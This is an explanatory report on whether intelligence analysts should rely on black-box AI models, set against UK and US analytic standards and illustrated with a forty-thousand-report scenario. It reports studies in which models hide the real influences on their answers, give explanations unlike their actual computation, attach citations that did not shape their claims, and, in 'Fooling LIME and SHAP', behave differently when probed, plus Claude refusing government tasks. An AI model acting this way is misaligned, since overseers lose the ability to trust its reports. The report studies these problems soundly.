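# When Intelligence Analysts Should and Should Not Use Black-Box AI Models

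## The question and the standards analysts work to

Intelligence analysts in government study intercepts, satellite images, newspapers, and reports from agents and diplomats, and tell ministers, officials and commanders what this material probably means. They can now give some of this work to AI models, which can process far more material than any team of people. But users cannot follow how the most capable models get from the material to an answer. Analysts therefore have to decide for each task whether such a model is worth using and how much to rely on it.

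Suppose an analyst has until tomorrow morning to judge whether a foreign army's exercise is cover for an attack. Forty thousand reports have some bearing on the question, and she can read perhaps two hundred. A model could process all of them overnight and estimate the chance of an attack at 80 per cent, or it could select the sixty reports that seem to matter most. She could not see how it reached either result. She can rely on the model, ignore it, or use it for a narrower task.

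Agencies are already adopting AI before the question is settled. Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, said in April 2026 that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). No human took part in writing that report, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, argued that it cannot wait for a "risk-free approach" to new technology because none exists (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, 2026). He is right, and reading by hand carries risks too, but that doesn't help anyone decide which risks to take on which question.

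### The analyst's work and where a model enters it

This report is about analysts who do all-source assessment, which means combining all kinds of secret and open information to answer a decision-maker's question. In Britain the central body for this is the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes for the Prime Minister and the National Security Council. It likens analysis to finding the pieces of a jigsaw and fitting them together, and assessment to understanding the picture when some pieces are missing. More than 1,700 people across the British government belong to the profession.

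*AI and expertise*, by a US counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another country's cabinet meetings, so they rely on a service with closer access to observe and interpret events for them. An analyst who uses a model delegates a second time. Policymakers can still ask the analyst to explain a conclusion, but the analyst may have nobody to ask how the model reached its output.

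*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is the fullest public source on the stages of the work and on much else in this subject. It describes a cycle of tasking, collection, processing and dissemination, and identifies collection and processing as the stages where AI is likely to enter. At collection, a model might translate intercepted speech, recognise objects in images or filter material gathered in bulk. The all-source analyst then receives a report that a model in another agency has already shaped. At processing, the analyst's own organisation might use a model to sort incoming reports, summarise them or look for trends. The CIA also plans to use AI later in the cycle. Ellis described AI "coworkers" that will help draft key judgements and compare drafts with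 the agency's professional standards, though he added that the technology "won't do the thinking for our analysts".

Hughes and colleagues use the term "AI-enriched intelligence" for intelligence that comes wholly or partly from machine learning or generative AI. They say the all-source analyst must consider the model's output alongside everything else known on the subject and tell the reader the output's limits, no matter where in the process the model was used.

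A *black-box model* is one whose outputs the user can see but who cannot follow how it produces them. This can be true even when nothing about the model is secret. An engineer may have access to every number inside a large language model (a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) and still be unable to say why it ranked one report above another. If asked for its reasons, the model produces another output, a *post-hoc explanation*, which may not match how it reached the original answer. An *explainable method*, such as a short list of rules, a small statistical model or a documented search, has steps that a person can follow and check.

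### The British and American standards

Both countries have written quality standards that an assessment must meet, so analysts do not make this choice on preference alone. The British standards come from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), an office within the Joint Intelligence Organisation. The current version, PHIA (2025), lists eight Common Analytical Standards. Hughes and colleagues had already considered how AI might affect each of the eight.

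| Standard | What PHIA asks of the analyst | Dangers from AI that Hughes and colleagues identify |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Keep political influence out and resist pressure to shape the answer | Flawed training data biases the output, and analysts who think the system infallible stop challenging it |
| Clear | Reason coherently, explain doubt, and separate judgements that rest on information from those that rest on assumption alone | The analyst cannot fully grasp the model's limitations |
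| Comprehensive | Use all sources of available and relevant information; consider their quality, age and possible deception; name critical gaps | A model tuned to familiar data searches the same haystack again and never looks in the others |
| Auditable | Keep a fully referenced version with the main evidence for and against each judgement, and record the methods | A single output may blend sources of very different reliability |
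| Relevant | Answer the question the customer asked | The model misses cultural or political context, or a badly framed question brings back an irrelevant answer |
| Rigorous | Choose fitting methods and weigh differing hypotheses systematically | The same narrowing of the search |
| Objective | Know one's own assumptions and make judgements that evidence could prove wrong | A biased model steers collection towards similarly biased data and then grows more confident |
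| Timely | Deliver while the product is still useful | Checking outputs by hand uses up the time saved |

The American rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of political consideration, timely, based on all available sources, and compliant with nine "tradecraft" standards. Several of the nine bear directly on opaque models. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methodologies, explain their uncertainty, distinguish underlying information from assumptions and judgements, and weigh alternative explanations. The directive is a little stricter than PHIA about method. PHIA tells analysts to record the techniques they used but lets them decide whether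 to mention these in the product, whereas the directive says the product itself should identify the methodologies behind its judgements.

ODNI did not write the directive with AI in mind, and McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, notes that it does not explicitly address the role of technology in analysis. McMahon, a senior US government analyst, took two of the nine tradecraft standards and worked out what a generative AI tool would have to do for its user to meet them. It would need to cite source documents so that the analyst could recreate the finding, mark which words came directly from a source, and separate facts from descriptions that add their own meaning. McMahon's example is a surveillance report on a suspected spy. The team saw the suspect run red lights, drive the wrong way down a one-way street and stop at the roadside. If a summary says only that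 the suspect "drove evasively", its reader cannot tell that this is a judgement about what the team saw.

Later rules have added to the directive without replacing it. In December 2024, ODNI issued a standard on how to cite open-source and commercial material, including services that run on AI, as Federal News Network reported. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* refers back to Directive 203 on analytic bias. Agencies sometimes enforce these standards publicly. In February 2026, Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 products that fell short of them, as CIA (2026) announced. The complaint was about political bias, not AI, but analysts can infer that a finished assessment may be reviewed years later, and that reviewers will want to see what it was based on.

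### What Iraq left in the rules

Both sets of standards owe much to the failure of intelligence on Iraq's weapons. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on those weapons that drew on assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee, the senior body that reviews and endorses such work. After the invasion, Lord Butler led a five-month review of the intelligence. The review reported in July 2004 and found "serious flaws" (Stinson, 2004, *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*). Several key judgements had not reflected how limited the underlying intelligence was. According to Hughes and colleagues, Butler wanted analysts to have access to a wide range of information, to be open about how reliable their sources were, and to work in a culture that welcomes challenge. The government responded by creating the post of professional head and adding a third more staff to write assessments,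 according to 4NI's *Foreign Secretary announces intelligence changes*.

Sir John Chilcot's broader inquiry into the war sharpened the criticism in 2016. It found that the committee should have told the Prime Minister that the intelligence had not established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons, as quoted in Thornton's *Chilcot report system under strain*. The committee never examined the hypothesis that Iraq might have no such weapons, according to The Independent's *Chilcot report*. The inquiry's *Executive Summary* adds that the judgements relied too heavily on Iraq's past behaviour as a guide to what it was doing at the time. In the United States, a faulty estimate of the same weapons programmes led to a 2004 law, which in turn led to Directive 203. Duffield's *Analytic Standards in the Context of Military Intelligence* counts the failure to foresee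 the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a second cause in both countries.

Butler asked for wider access to information, but the more serious complaints were that analysts gave weak sources too much weight and that nobody tested the belief everyone shared. This history helps explain why the rules insist so much on tracing each judgement to its evidence. An opaque model could repeat these faults in a form that is harder to spot. Hughes and colleagues warn that a system trained on past military intelligence may repeat historical assessments instead of analysing present circumstances. That is very close to what Chilcot found people doing in 2002, although a committee of people leaves minutes that others can check.

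### Where the standards pull apart

If the analyst with forty thousand reports reads two hundred and writes from those, she can footnote every judgement, but her assessment rests on half a per cent of the material. If she adopts the model's figure of 80 per cent, she can cover all the reports by morning, but she can cite only the model. Using the model therefore makes her assessment more "comprehensive" and "timely" but less "auditable" and "clear".

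The British system for stating uncertainty has the same difficulty. Analysts give each key judgement a confidence rating, which PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) bases on the information behind the judgement, how rigorously analysts examined that information, and how complex and volatile the subject is. A model that reads everything improves the information behind a judgement, but leaves the analyst with little basis for judging how rigorously it was examined, because the model did the examining.

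Intelligence professionals disagree about whether timeliness or thoroughness should give way when the two conflict. Sherman Kent, a veteran of America's wartime intelligence service, held that incomplete or late analysis is useless, and The Cipher Brief's *Case for analytic tradecraft reform* revives his view. Edmondson, a senior US naval intelligence analyst, worries instead in *Judgment Under tempo* that digital platforms that reward speed gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, without causing any immediate error that would reveal the problem. Some of this disagreement goes away once the kind of work is specified. Duffield points out that a tactical military unit may plan and carry out a mission in under 24 hours, so timeliness matters more there, while an assessment that might support an invasion needs thoroughness first.

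The conflict also depends on what the analyst takes from the model. If she takes only its list of sixty reports, reads them and writes from them, each judgement can be traced to a document that a person has read, so her work is still "auditable". But she cannot see why the model left out the other 39,940 reports, so she cannot be sure her work is "comprehensive", the standard that seemed to recommend the model. The conflict is most serious when the output is itself the evidence, as with the 80 per cent.

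Hughes and colleagues argue that refusing AI can breach the standard of comprehensive coverage, which requires an assessment to rest on all available and relevant information. In the body of their report, they say this applies only if someone has first demonstrated that AI yields insights beyond what other methods can reach. In the executive summary, they omit that condition and write that not using AI "risks contravening" the standard. The conditional version is better, because an untested model may process forty thousand reports without drawing anything sound from them.

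AI could arguably make analysis easier to audit. The Cipher Brief's *After the intelligence cycle* notes that a finished assessment omits most of the work behind it, such as the hypotheses the analyst considered and the source biases she weighed, and that well-designed tools could record this work as it happens. Such a log would improve on most current practice. It would show what the analyst asked and what the model returned, but not how the model produced its answer.

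Neither ODNI nor PHIA ranks its standards. ODNI asks analysts to apply them to suit the product's purpose, sources, timeline and customers, and PHIA lets each organisation build on its list. Neither document settles whether an analyst is right to trade some auditability for coverage, or the reverse.

### The Turing report's rule

The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the Turing report, which appeared in April 2024. Its advice on when to use AI takes up one paragraph. If an explainable method could answer the problem comprehensively, the analyst should prefer it, because a black-box model may add unnecessary risk. Otherwise, the analyst should look critically at the model and its data, and weigh the model's drawbacks, such as lost transparency, against its benefits, such as speed and coverage. The analyst should also consider the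 risks of not using AI, such as missing a key insight. One government interviewee called this weighing "context assurance". The phrase is useful because a model has to be fit for the particular question and setting, whatever its general record.

This is sensible, and the last part corrects a common bias, since people tend to assume that going without the new tool is the safe choice. But much depends on how "comprehensively" is interpreted. An analyst can explain every hit from a keyword search of the forty thousand reports, but the search will miss any report whose author used a code name that nobody thought to search for. To know whether the search answered the question comprehensively, the analyst would need some idea of what it missed.

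The rule rests on informed opinion. Between June 2023 and January 2024 the researchers reviewed the literature, held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, and ran a separate exercise with 16 senior officials. That is good evidence of how people in the British system think about these tools. The researchers did not run a model on an intelligence problem and count its errors, so the study cannot show how often the trade is worthwhile. It covered only strategic decisions, leaving out tactical work and deliberate attacks on the models. The researchers also described highly complex opaque systems as a near-future development, two years before the CIA disclosed its machine-written report. The rule still holds up well enough because it does not depend on how good the models are, though the outcome of the weighing does.

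The report does not include a procedure for weighing lost transparency against added coverage. It has no common scale for the two, no threshold, and no way to estimate the risk of a missed insight. Two careful analysts could apply it to the same forty thousand reports and reach opposite decisions, and each could cite a standard in support. To do better, they would need to know how often the model errs on this kind of question, how likely they are to notice its errors, how much a simpler method would miss, and whether a missed attack would do more harm than a false alarm.

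## What a black-box model hides and what explanations recover

The analyst with forty thousand reports cannot see how the model arrived at 80 per cent, for several reasons. One is the model's complexity. A large language model turns text into numbers, combines them with billions of other numbers that it acquired in training (its weights), and turns the result back into text. Nobody can follow that much arithmetic, so the analyst cannot check whether the estimate rests on relevant evidence. It might have risen because a field hospital had moved, or because many of the reports follow a template that one overseas station uses in a crisis.

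Most commercial developers also don't release their training data. If that data included a newspaper's claim that the army is preparing for war, the analyst may later read the story and count it as independent support for the model's view. She can't check whether the model was trained on it. She also can't tell whether a model that does well on past crises is inferring their outcomes or repeating them from its training data. Developers can choose to avoid this kind of opacity. The American institute AI2 publishes the data, code and weights of its OLMo models, so anyone can search the data for the newspaper story, although the models' arithmetic is still just as hard to follow.

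A vendor may also withhold the instructions and filters it has placed around a model, and may swap the model for a newer one. An analyst who gets 80 per cent on Monday and 60 per cent on Thursday then cannot check whether the reports changed or the model did. (Drift is a separate problem, in which the model stays the same while the material it meets changes.)

Before an intercept reaches an all-source analyst, one model may have translated it, another summarised it, and another selected it from the pile. The analyst cannot check what each model in this chain dropped or added unless someone kept the input to every stage. Ordinary record-keeping can solve this problem, although it cannot explain the calculations inside each model. Without those records, a chain can produce an error large enough to overturn a judgement.

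### Two summaries of one report

Suppose an agent reports that an army field hospital near the border has received blood. Blood spoils quickly, and armies seldom move it for an exercise. The agency that runs the agent uses a model to summarise the report as "blood stocks delivered to forward hospital". It also shares the full text with an allied service. The ally's model summarises it in another language, and the ally sends back a translation: "medical units near the border preparing for casualties". Both summaries end up among the forty thousand reports. The analyst's own model processes them and writes that two sources point to medical preparations for war.

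Suppose the analyst had judged the chance of an attack to be 20 per cent, or odds of one to four, and that a report like the agent's is four times as likely to arrive if an attack is coming as if it isn't. One report multiplies the odds by four, which raises the chance to 50 per cent. A second, independent report of the same strength would multiply them by four again, raising the chance to 80 per cent. An analyst who mistakes the two summaries for two independent sources will therefore estimate 80 per cent when the evidence supports 50. A language model may not do this calculation explicitly, but a reader who accepts the phrase "two sources" makes the same mistake.

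Circular reporting is much older than AI, but models make it harder to spot because they reword text. A person who sees the same odd phrase in two reports suspects a common origin, and each automatic summary or translation removes some of those phrases. Models also make it easy to summarise everything at every stage, which creates more copies that analysts could mistake for independent reports.

Hughes and colleagues found that senior officials were more willing to trust AI-enriched intelligence when interpretable, non-AI sources corroborated it. This is reasonable, but corroboration only helps if the second source has a different origin. A diplomat's hand-written telegram might rely on the same agent as the AI-enriched report. Agreement between two AI models is also weak corroboration if they processed the same reports or were trained on the same text. Every summary should therefore carry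 the serial number of the original report, so that the analyst can count originals rather than summaries. Where secrecy rules require removing the number, she has to ask the agency that holds the source whether the reports share an origin.

### Vendor control and the Anthropic dispute

In 2026, American courts faced the question of how much power a vendor keeps over a model after delivery. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's language model Claude since 2024, and by January 2026 the terms of use allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence with it. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract permitting all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

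The department's case began with a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. Michael warned that the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", with possible hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a war. In court the government retreated from the claim about real-time interference and argued that Anthropic might supply a poisoned replacement. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, raises the more general worry that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure what a mission-critical tool will do.

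Anthropic answered with evidence about how the government's version works, and the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes that evidence as unrebutted. Once the model is on government systems, the company cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. The model is static, and Anthropic can only offer a replacement, which the department and outside cloud providers test before approving. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the designation under one of the laws was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, and that the record contained no reason to expect sabotage.

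A month later, an appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held by two votes to one that the department had ample support for seeing a security risk. The majority noted that Anthropic admits it trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. A dispute over the model's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. It took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

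Some of the disagreement comes from the statutes. The law before Judge Lin concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law before the appeals court covers "any person" who might manipulate a system to disrupt its use. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a narrower set of threats. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing. For now the appeals ruling stands, so the exclusion under that law remains in force.

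Whatever the law turns out to be, the two rulings are consistent on the facts. Anthropic could not access a model running on government machines, but it had shaped the model's behaviour before delivery. An analyst would notice some of that influence, such as a refusal. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found Claude refusing some requests because staff were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. But if a new version gave slightly less weight to certain kinds of report, the output would look normal. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the appeal hearing, but that is equally true of every rival's model. With any vendor, it is useful for an agency to run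 the model on its own machines, record the exact version in the audit file, and keep the old version so that someone can put the same question to both.

### LIME and SHAP

None of those precautions helps analysts understand the model's arithmetic. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) sorts the techniques researchers have developed for this into local explanations, which account for one particular output, and mechanistic interpretability, which studies the model's inner workings. LIME and SHAP are the best-known local techniques. With both, the user changes the inputs, observes how the output changes, and infers which inputs mattered. The user doesn't need access to the model's interior or help from its vendor.

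LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced it in 2016. The user takes the case that needs explaining, makes many copies with some of the words or facts removed, and runs the black-box model on every copy. She gives each copy a weight, which is higher the more closely the copy resembles the original. Then she fits a simple model to the results, usually a short weighted sum. Formally, LIME selects the simple model g that minimises

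Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the altered copies z, f(z) is the black-box output for a copy, π(z) is the copy's weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g short. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

SHAP, or Shapley additive explanations, came from Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee in 2017. It rests on work in game theory by Lloyd Shapley, who asked in 1953 how players who earn something together should divide it. Shapley's method is to bring in the players one at a time, note how much the total rises when each arrives, repeat this for every possible order of arrival, and take each player's average. In SHAP the players are the model's inputs, and the earnings are the gap between the model's output and its baseline. The share of input i, out of n inputs, is

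φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the model's output when it receives only those inputs. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Suppose a small model estimates the chance of an attack from whether an army has moved blood supplies toward the front, cancelled leave, and gone silent on the radio. Running the model on every combination of these three yes-or-no inputs gives eight estimates.

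| Facts given to the model | Estimated chance of attack |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Blood | 40% |
| Leave | 30% |
| Silence | 20% |
| Blood and leave | 50% |
| Blood and silence | 70% |
| Leave and silence | 30% |
| All three | 80% |

The three facts together raise the estimate by 60 points, from 20 to 80. The formula calculates blood's share as a weighted average of the points it adds to each possible set of the other facts. Blood adds 20 points to no facts at all (weight 1/3), 20 to leave (1/6), 50 to silence (1/6), and 50 to leave and silence together (1/3). The weighted total is 6.7 + 3.3 + 8.3 + 16.7, which is 35. Leave always adds 10, so its share is 10. Silence adds 30 if blood is already there and nothing otherwise. Blood comes before silence in half of all orders, so silence's share is 15. The shares of 35, 10 and 15 sum to 60. Shapley proved that only this method produces shares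 that always sum to the total, treats interchangeable players (here, the facts) alike, gives nothing to a player who never contributes, and gives each player the sum of its separate shares when two games are combined.

LIME can give a different answer from SHAP for the same model, depending on which cases the analyst fits it to. If she uses only the original case and the three copies with one fact missing, the coefficients are 50 for blood, 10 for leave and 30 for silence. If she uses all eight combinations and weights them equally, they are 35, 10 and 15, the same as SHAP. Both sets of numbers describe the model correctly. The first shows how the model's output would change if one fact turned out to be false, which is probably what an analyst wants to know, while the second divides credit for the output among the facts. She needs to know which set she is looking at, and a bar chart headed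 "feature importance" rarely makes that clear.

SHAP also requires the user to decide what it means for a fact to be missing, and the baseline of 20 per cent depends on that decision. Some combinations, such as radio silence with soldiers still on leave, may hardly ever occur, so the model's output for them means little. The number of combinations doubles with every input. The sixty reports that the analyst's model selected have more than a billion billion combinations, so software has to estimate the shares from a sample. Both techniques also rely on artificial inputs, which a dishonest developer can exploit. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built biased models that detected such inputs and gave unbiased outputs for them.

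Even an accurate explanation shows only how the model used its inputs, not where they came from. Suppose SHAP treats the two summaries of the agent's report as two inputs. The model gives 20 per cent with neither, 50 with either and 80 with both, so each summary receives 30 points. The chart would show two equally strong pieces of evidence. The analyst would learn that the estimate depends on the blood delivery, which would tell her which report to examine first, but she would still have to find out for herself that both summaries came from the same report.

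### A model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before they answer. The chain of thought may not be a reliable audit trail, even though it looks like a much richer explanation and an analyst can read it as she would a colleague's draft.

Whether a model's account of its reasoning deserves that treatment depends on whether the account is faithful. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, in which a faithful account "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". An account can fail by including steps that played no part in the prediction or by leaving out something that did. Researchers look for these failures by interfering with the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes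 some simple tests, such as asking for the answer without any reasoning or replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) looked for omissions on a large scale by giving 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) 498 multiple-choice questions, first plain and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint cited a Stanford professor who favoured that answer. Another told the model that it had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation, and others planted a supposed answer key. Across five kinds of written hint, the models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times. The hint almost certainly caused these switches, so a faithful explanation of the answer would have to mention it.

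Another AI model, acting as judge, found that the models acknowledged the hint in their written reasoning in 69.7 per cent of these cases. In the other cases, more than 3,000 of them, they gave other reasons or none. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best, and model size explained very little of the difference. By type of hint, the rate was 79.4 per cent for an answer supposedly taken from a database without permission, 53.9 per cent for the professor and 35.5 per cent for the model's own supposed earlier answer. The last two should worry intelligence analysts most. The models were most likely to leave these influences out of their reasoning, and a prompt carries the same sort of pressure when it mentions what the head of the desk believes or includes last month's assessment.

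These figures are approximate. A second way of classifying the same cases put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent. The hints were blunt, and each question had four fixed answers, unlike most questions about foreign armies. For anyone buying a tool, the difference between the models' working notes and their final answers matters more. A rough keyword search found some acknowledgement of the hints in about 87.5 per cent of the working notes but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers that users see. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. If a product hides the working notes and shows an explanation with the answer, the analyst is probably getting the less informative text.

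Even when a model's written reasoning leaves nothing out, the reader may not be able to tell which steps affected the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) stopped a model after each step of its reasoning on a mathematics problem, let it finish 50 times from that point, and recorded how often it reached its original answer. If the rate jumped after a step, that step had mattered. In one solution the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark had no effect on the rate, but the second, which looked much the same, raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent.

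Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. Extra training brought one of these models close to that limit on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but it remained poor on those that ended in a right one. In many cases the outcome hardly depended on the steps. When the researchers switched on a small model's long-form reasoning, the share of responses that were likely to end correctly before the first step, and stayed that way throughout, rose from 24 to 61 per cent. These were small models doing mathematics, so the numbers may not hold for the large models that agencies buy.

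Models can also correct a mistake internally but leave it in the written steps, according to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026). A reader who spots the mistake might reject a sound answer.

The model's reasoning can still be worth reading. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that it can be very informative for monitoring even when it is not strictly faithful, and Du and colleagues point to research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to get the answer. The evidence suggests that an analyst has good grounds to distrust the output and look again if the reasoning contains a false date or relies on a report she knows to be discredited, but that she learns little if it reads well. When the answer matters, she can run a small version of Young's experiment by removing the desk head's opinion from the prompt and asking again.

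### Citations as a way to check

A citation, by contrast, lets an analyst check a claim without showing her how the model reached it. For most factual statements, she doesn't need to know how. Suppose the model writes that the hospital received blood on 3 March and cites report 17. The analyst can open report 17 and see whether it records the delivery. This works even if the model would have written the same sentence without report 17, because she is now relying on the report. McMahon asked for the same thing from AI tools, enough of a trail for an analyst to recreate the finding.

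This saves time only if the citations are accurate, and often they are not. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) tested seven language models on 800 medical questions and checked whether the cited sources supported the models' statements. Depending on the model, the sources did not fully support 50 to 90 per cent of responses. For OpenAI's GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of individual statements lacked support. GPT-4o is now old, and current models may well do better. But at that rate, a summary with twenty cited statements would contain about six unsupported ones, and an analyst would have to open all twenty sources to find them.

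A citation can also be accurate without being the reason for the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of whether a model had relied on the documents it cited, and estimates that up to 57 per cent of citations were attached to something the model would have written anyway. This hardly matters for a plain fact, which the document supports either way, but it matters a good deal for a judgement. If the model writes that an attack is likely and cites five reports, all five may be genuine and relevant while the estimate comes from a pattern in the training data. An analyst who read the five reports would not discover this, or learn of a sixth report that pointed the other way.

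Citations are therefore useful for statements that an analyst can check against a single document. She cannot use them to verify the 80 per cent estimate, and if she reads the cited reports and forms her own view, she is again using the model only to find reports.

### Looking inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to trace the calculations a model uses to produce its output. Researchers look for patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas and trace how one pattern triggers another. They then suppress or strengthen a pattern to see whether the output changes as predicted. This last step gives the method an advantage over a written explanation because it tests whether the supposed cause is real.

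*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models at the time. It found that when the model added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the rough size of the sum and another worked out the final digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the one. The answer and the arithmetic in the explanation were correct, but the model had used a different procedure from the one it described.

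This is the only remedy that addresses complexity directly, but it is far from ready for an analyst with a deadline. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were much shorter than forty thousand reports. The method also requires the model's weights, which an agency has if it uses an open-weight model. If it rents a commercial model, it usually depends on the vendor to inspect it. For now, the technique is better suited to specialists who study a model for weeks before anyone uses it.

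### The comparison with human analysts

Defenders of black-box models often reply, with good evidence, that human reasoning is hidden too. *Telling more than we can know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Young ran a related test on the language models, and moving a wrong answer to the top of the list changed the models' answer in only 186 of 5,976 runs.

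An experienced analyst who feels that an exercise "looks wrong" may be no better than the shoppers at explaining why. The written standards allow for this by requiring a record of the evidence for and against a judgement, without requiring an account of what happened in the analyst's brain. Rejecting a model only because its inner workings are obscure would therefore be inconsistent.

The comparison with a human analyst is limited, because colleagues can judge her reliability even when part of her reasoning is hidden. They have usually watched her work for years and know that she is good on logistics and too quick to believe émigrés. They can ask her what would change her mind and hold her to the answer next month. Her mistakes are also partly her own, so a colleague at the next desk may not share them. If analysts at every desk use the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once,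 and their agreement will look like corroboration. Unlike a model, an analyst also takes responsibility for the assessment by signing it, and she may have to defend it to an inquiry.

In one respect, a model is easier to examine than a human analyst. Someone can rerun it in minutes on the forty thousand reports without the one about the blood, then repeat the test fifty times, leaving out a different report each time. The same test can't be run on an analyst because she can't forget a report she has read. Agencies that excuse a model's opacity by pointing to human opacity ought at least to run these tests.

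## When an explainable method can do the job

An analyst needs to worry about opacity only if no simpler method can do the job, so the Turing report's rule starts with explainable methods. The analyst with forty thousand reports can choose from several such methods, all older than the language model she is using.

### Five explainable methods

Most analysts would start with a documented keyword search. The analyst writes down the search terms, spelling variants, databases and dates, so that a colleague can run the same search and get the same reports. She can also estimate how many relevant reports it missed. Suppose the search returns 1,000 reports and she reads a random 100 of the other 39,000, which takes up half the reading she can do by morning. If two of them matter, about 780 of the 39,000 probably do. Because the sample is so small, the true number could be from about 100 to 2,700,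 but even the low figure means that she cannot answer the question comprehensively from the search results alone.

A points-based score is a list of warning signs, each worth a fixed number of points. Moving blood to the front might count for three points, cancelling leave for one and radio silence for one, with a total of four triggering a warning. Anyone can check the addition, but each sign always adds the same number of points, whatever the other signs show. In the three-fact model used earlier to illustrate SHAP, radio silence raised the chance of an attack only if the army had also moved blood. The score adds a point for silence either way, so a silent army looks more threatening even when no blood has moved. A small decision tree can treat the two cases differently because it is a series of yes-or-no questions, and each answer determines the next question. The question about silence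 would come only after a "yes" on blood.

A logistic regression works out the points from past cases. It has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where p is the chance of an attack, each x is 1 if a warning sign is present and 0 if it isn't, and the b's are the weights that best fit what happened before. Each weight multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. A weight of 1.39 for blood multiplies them by four, which takes a chance of 20 per cent to 50. The difficulty is finding the past cases. If this army has held only a dozen comparable exercises, a regression fitted to them is perfectly transparent and close to worthless.

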